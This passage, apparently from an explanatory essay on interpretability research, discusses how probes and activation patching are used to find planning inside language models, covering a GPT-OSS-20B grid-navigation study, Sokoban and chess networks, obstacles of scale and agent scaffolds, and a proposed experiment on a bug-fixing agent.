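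In the work closest to an agent's task, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, moved through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. Researchers trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The probe got the first four moves right 13% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 9% of the time afterwards. Its accuracy on the next move alone rose from 40% to 54%. Reasoning thus seemed to replace information about the longer route with information about the next move.

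Random guessing among four directions would get four moves right only 0.4% of the time. A probe could easily beat that by decoding only the direction of the goal, because routes through a grid often run straight for several squares. This probe was a small transformer, the same type of network as the model, so it could have done some of the route-finding itself. Here too, the researchers tested only what they could decode, not whether changing the decoded information would change the route.

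The model's behaviour in the same study is another reason for caution. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, as a model planning over subgoals would. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. A planner would have no reason to go there. The model had probably learned from other games and stories to collect keys, and when there was a door, this habit would lead to the same moves as a plan.

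### From single networks to whole agents

These methods work best when the researcher can guess what a plan would look like. In Sokoban and chess, each square has its own activations, and a future move has an obvious place on the board. A repair to a Python project has no such layout. The researcher has to choose in advance which concepts to look for, and if a probe finds nothing, the model may represent its plan in another form. In the GPT-OSS-20B study, linear probes reconstructed about 39% of the grid correctly, while more flexible probes reconstructed about 70%. But the more flexible a probe is, the more of the grid it might be computing itself instead of reading from the model's activations.

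Scale is another obstacle. The Sokoban networks are tiny by current standards, and the largest models in which Hanna and Ameisen traced features have 14 billion parameters. They note that such work on open models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, because few have transcoders. The plans studied also reach only about eight tokens ahead for a rhyme and three or four turns ahead for a chess move. Frontier agents may well plan more than the small models do, since Hanna and Ameisen found that latent planning increased with size, but outside researchers cannot examine the internals of most of those models.

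A plan is harder to find in an agent that runs a model inside a scaffold than in a single network. If the scaffold leaves earlier reasoning out of the next prompt, a plan in the activations is lost unless the model forms it again. Part of the plan may also be in a file of notes or in another model's output. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. could examine everything that determined their agent's actions because it was a single network.

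Still, a company with access to its model's activations could start by studying one decision. Suppose the bug-fixing agent must choose between editing a function and editing the code that calls it. Researchers could prepare two versions of the project that differ in one detail, so that editing the function breaks a test in only one of them. They would train a probe on many such pairs to detect the coming failure before the model writes about it or runs anything. Then they would patch the relevant activations from the version where the edit is harmless into the other and, as a control, patch activations for an unrelated detail. If only the first patch makes the model edit the function, its choice depended on the predicted failure. To show that the model compares the two edits, they would have to repeat the test for the failure that the other edit would cause, and find that the choice depends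 on both predicted failures.
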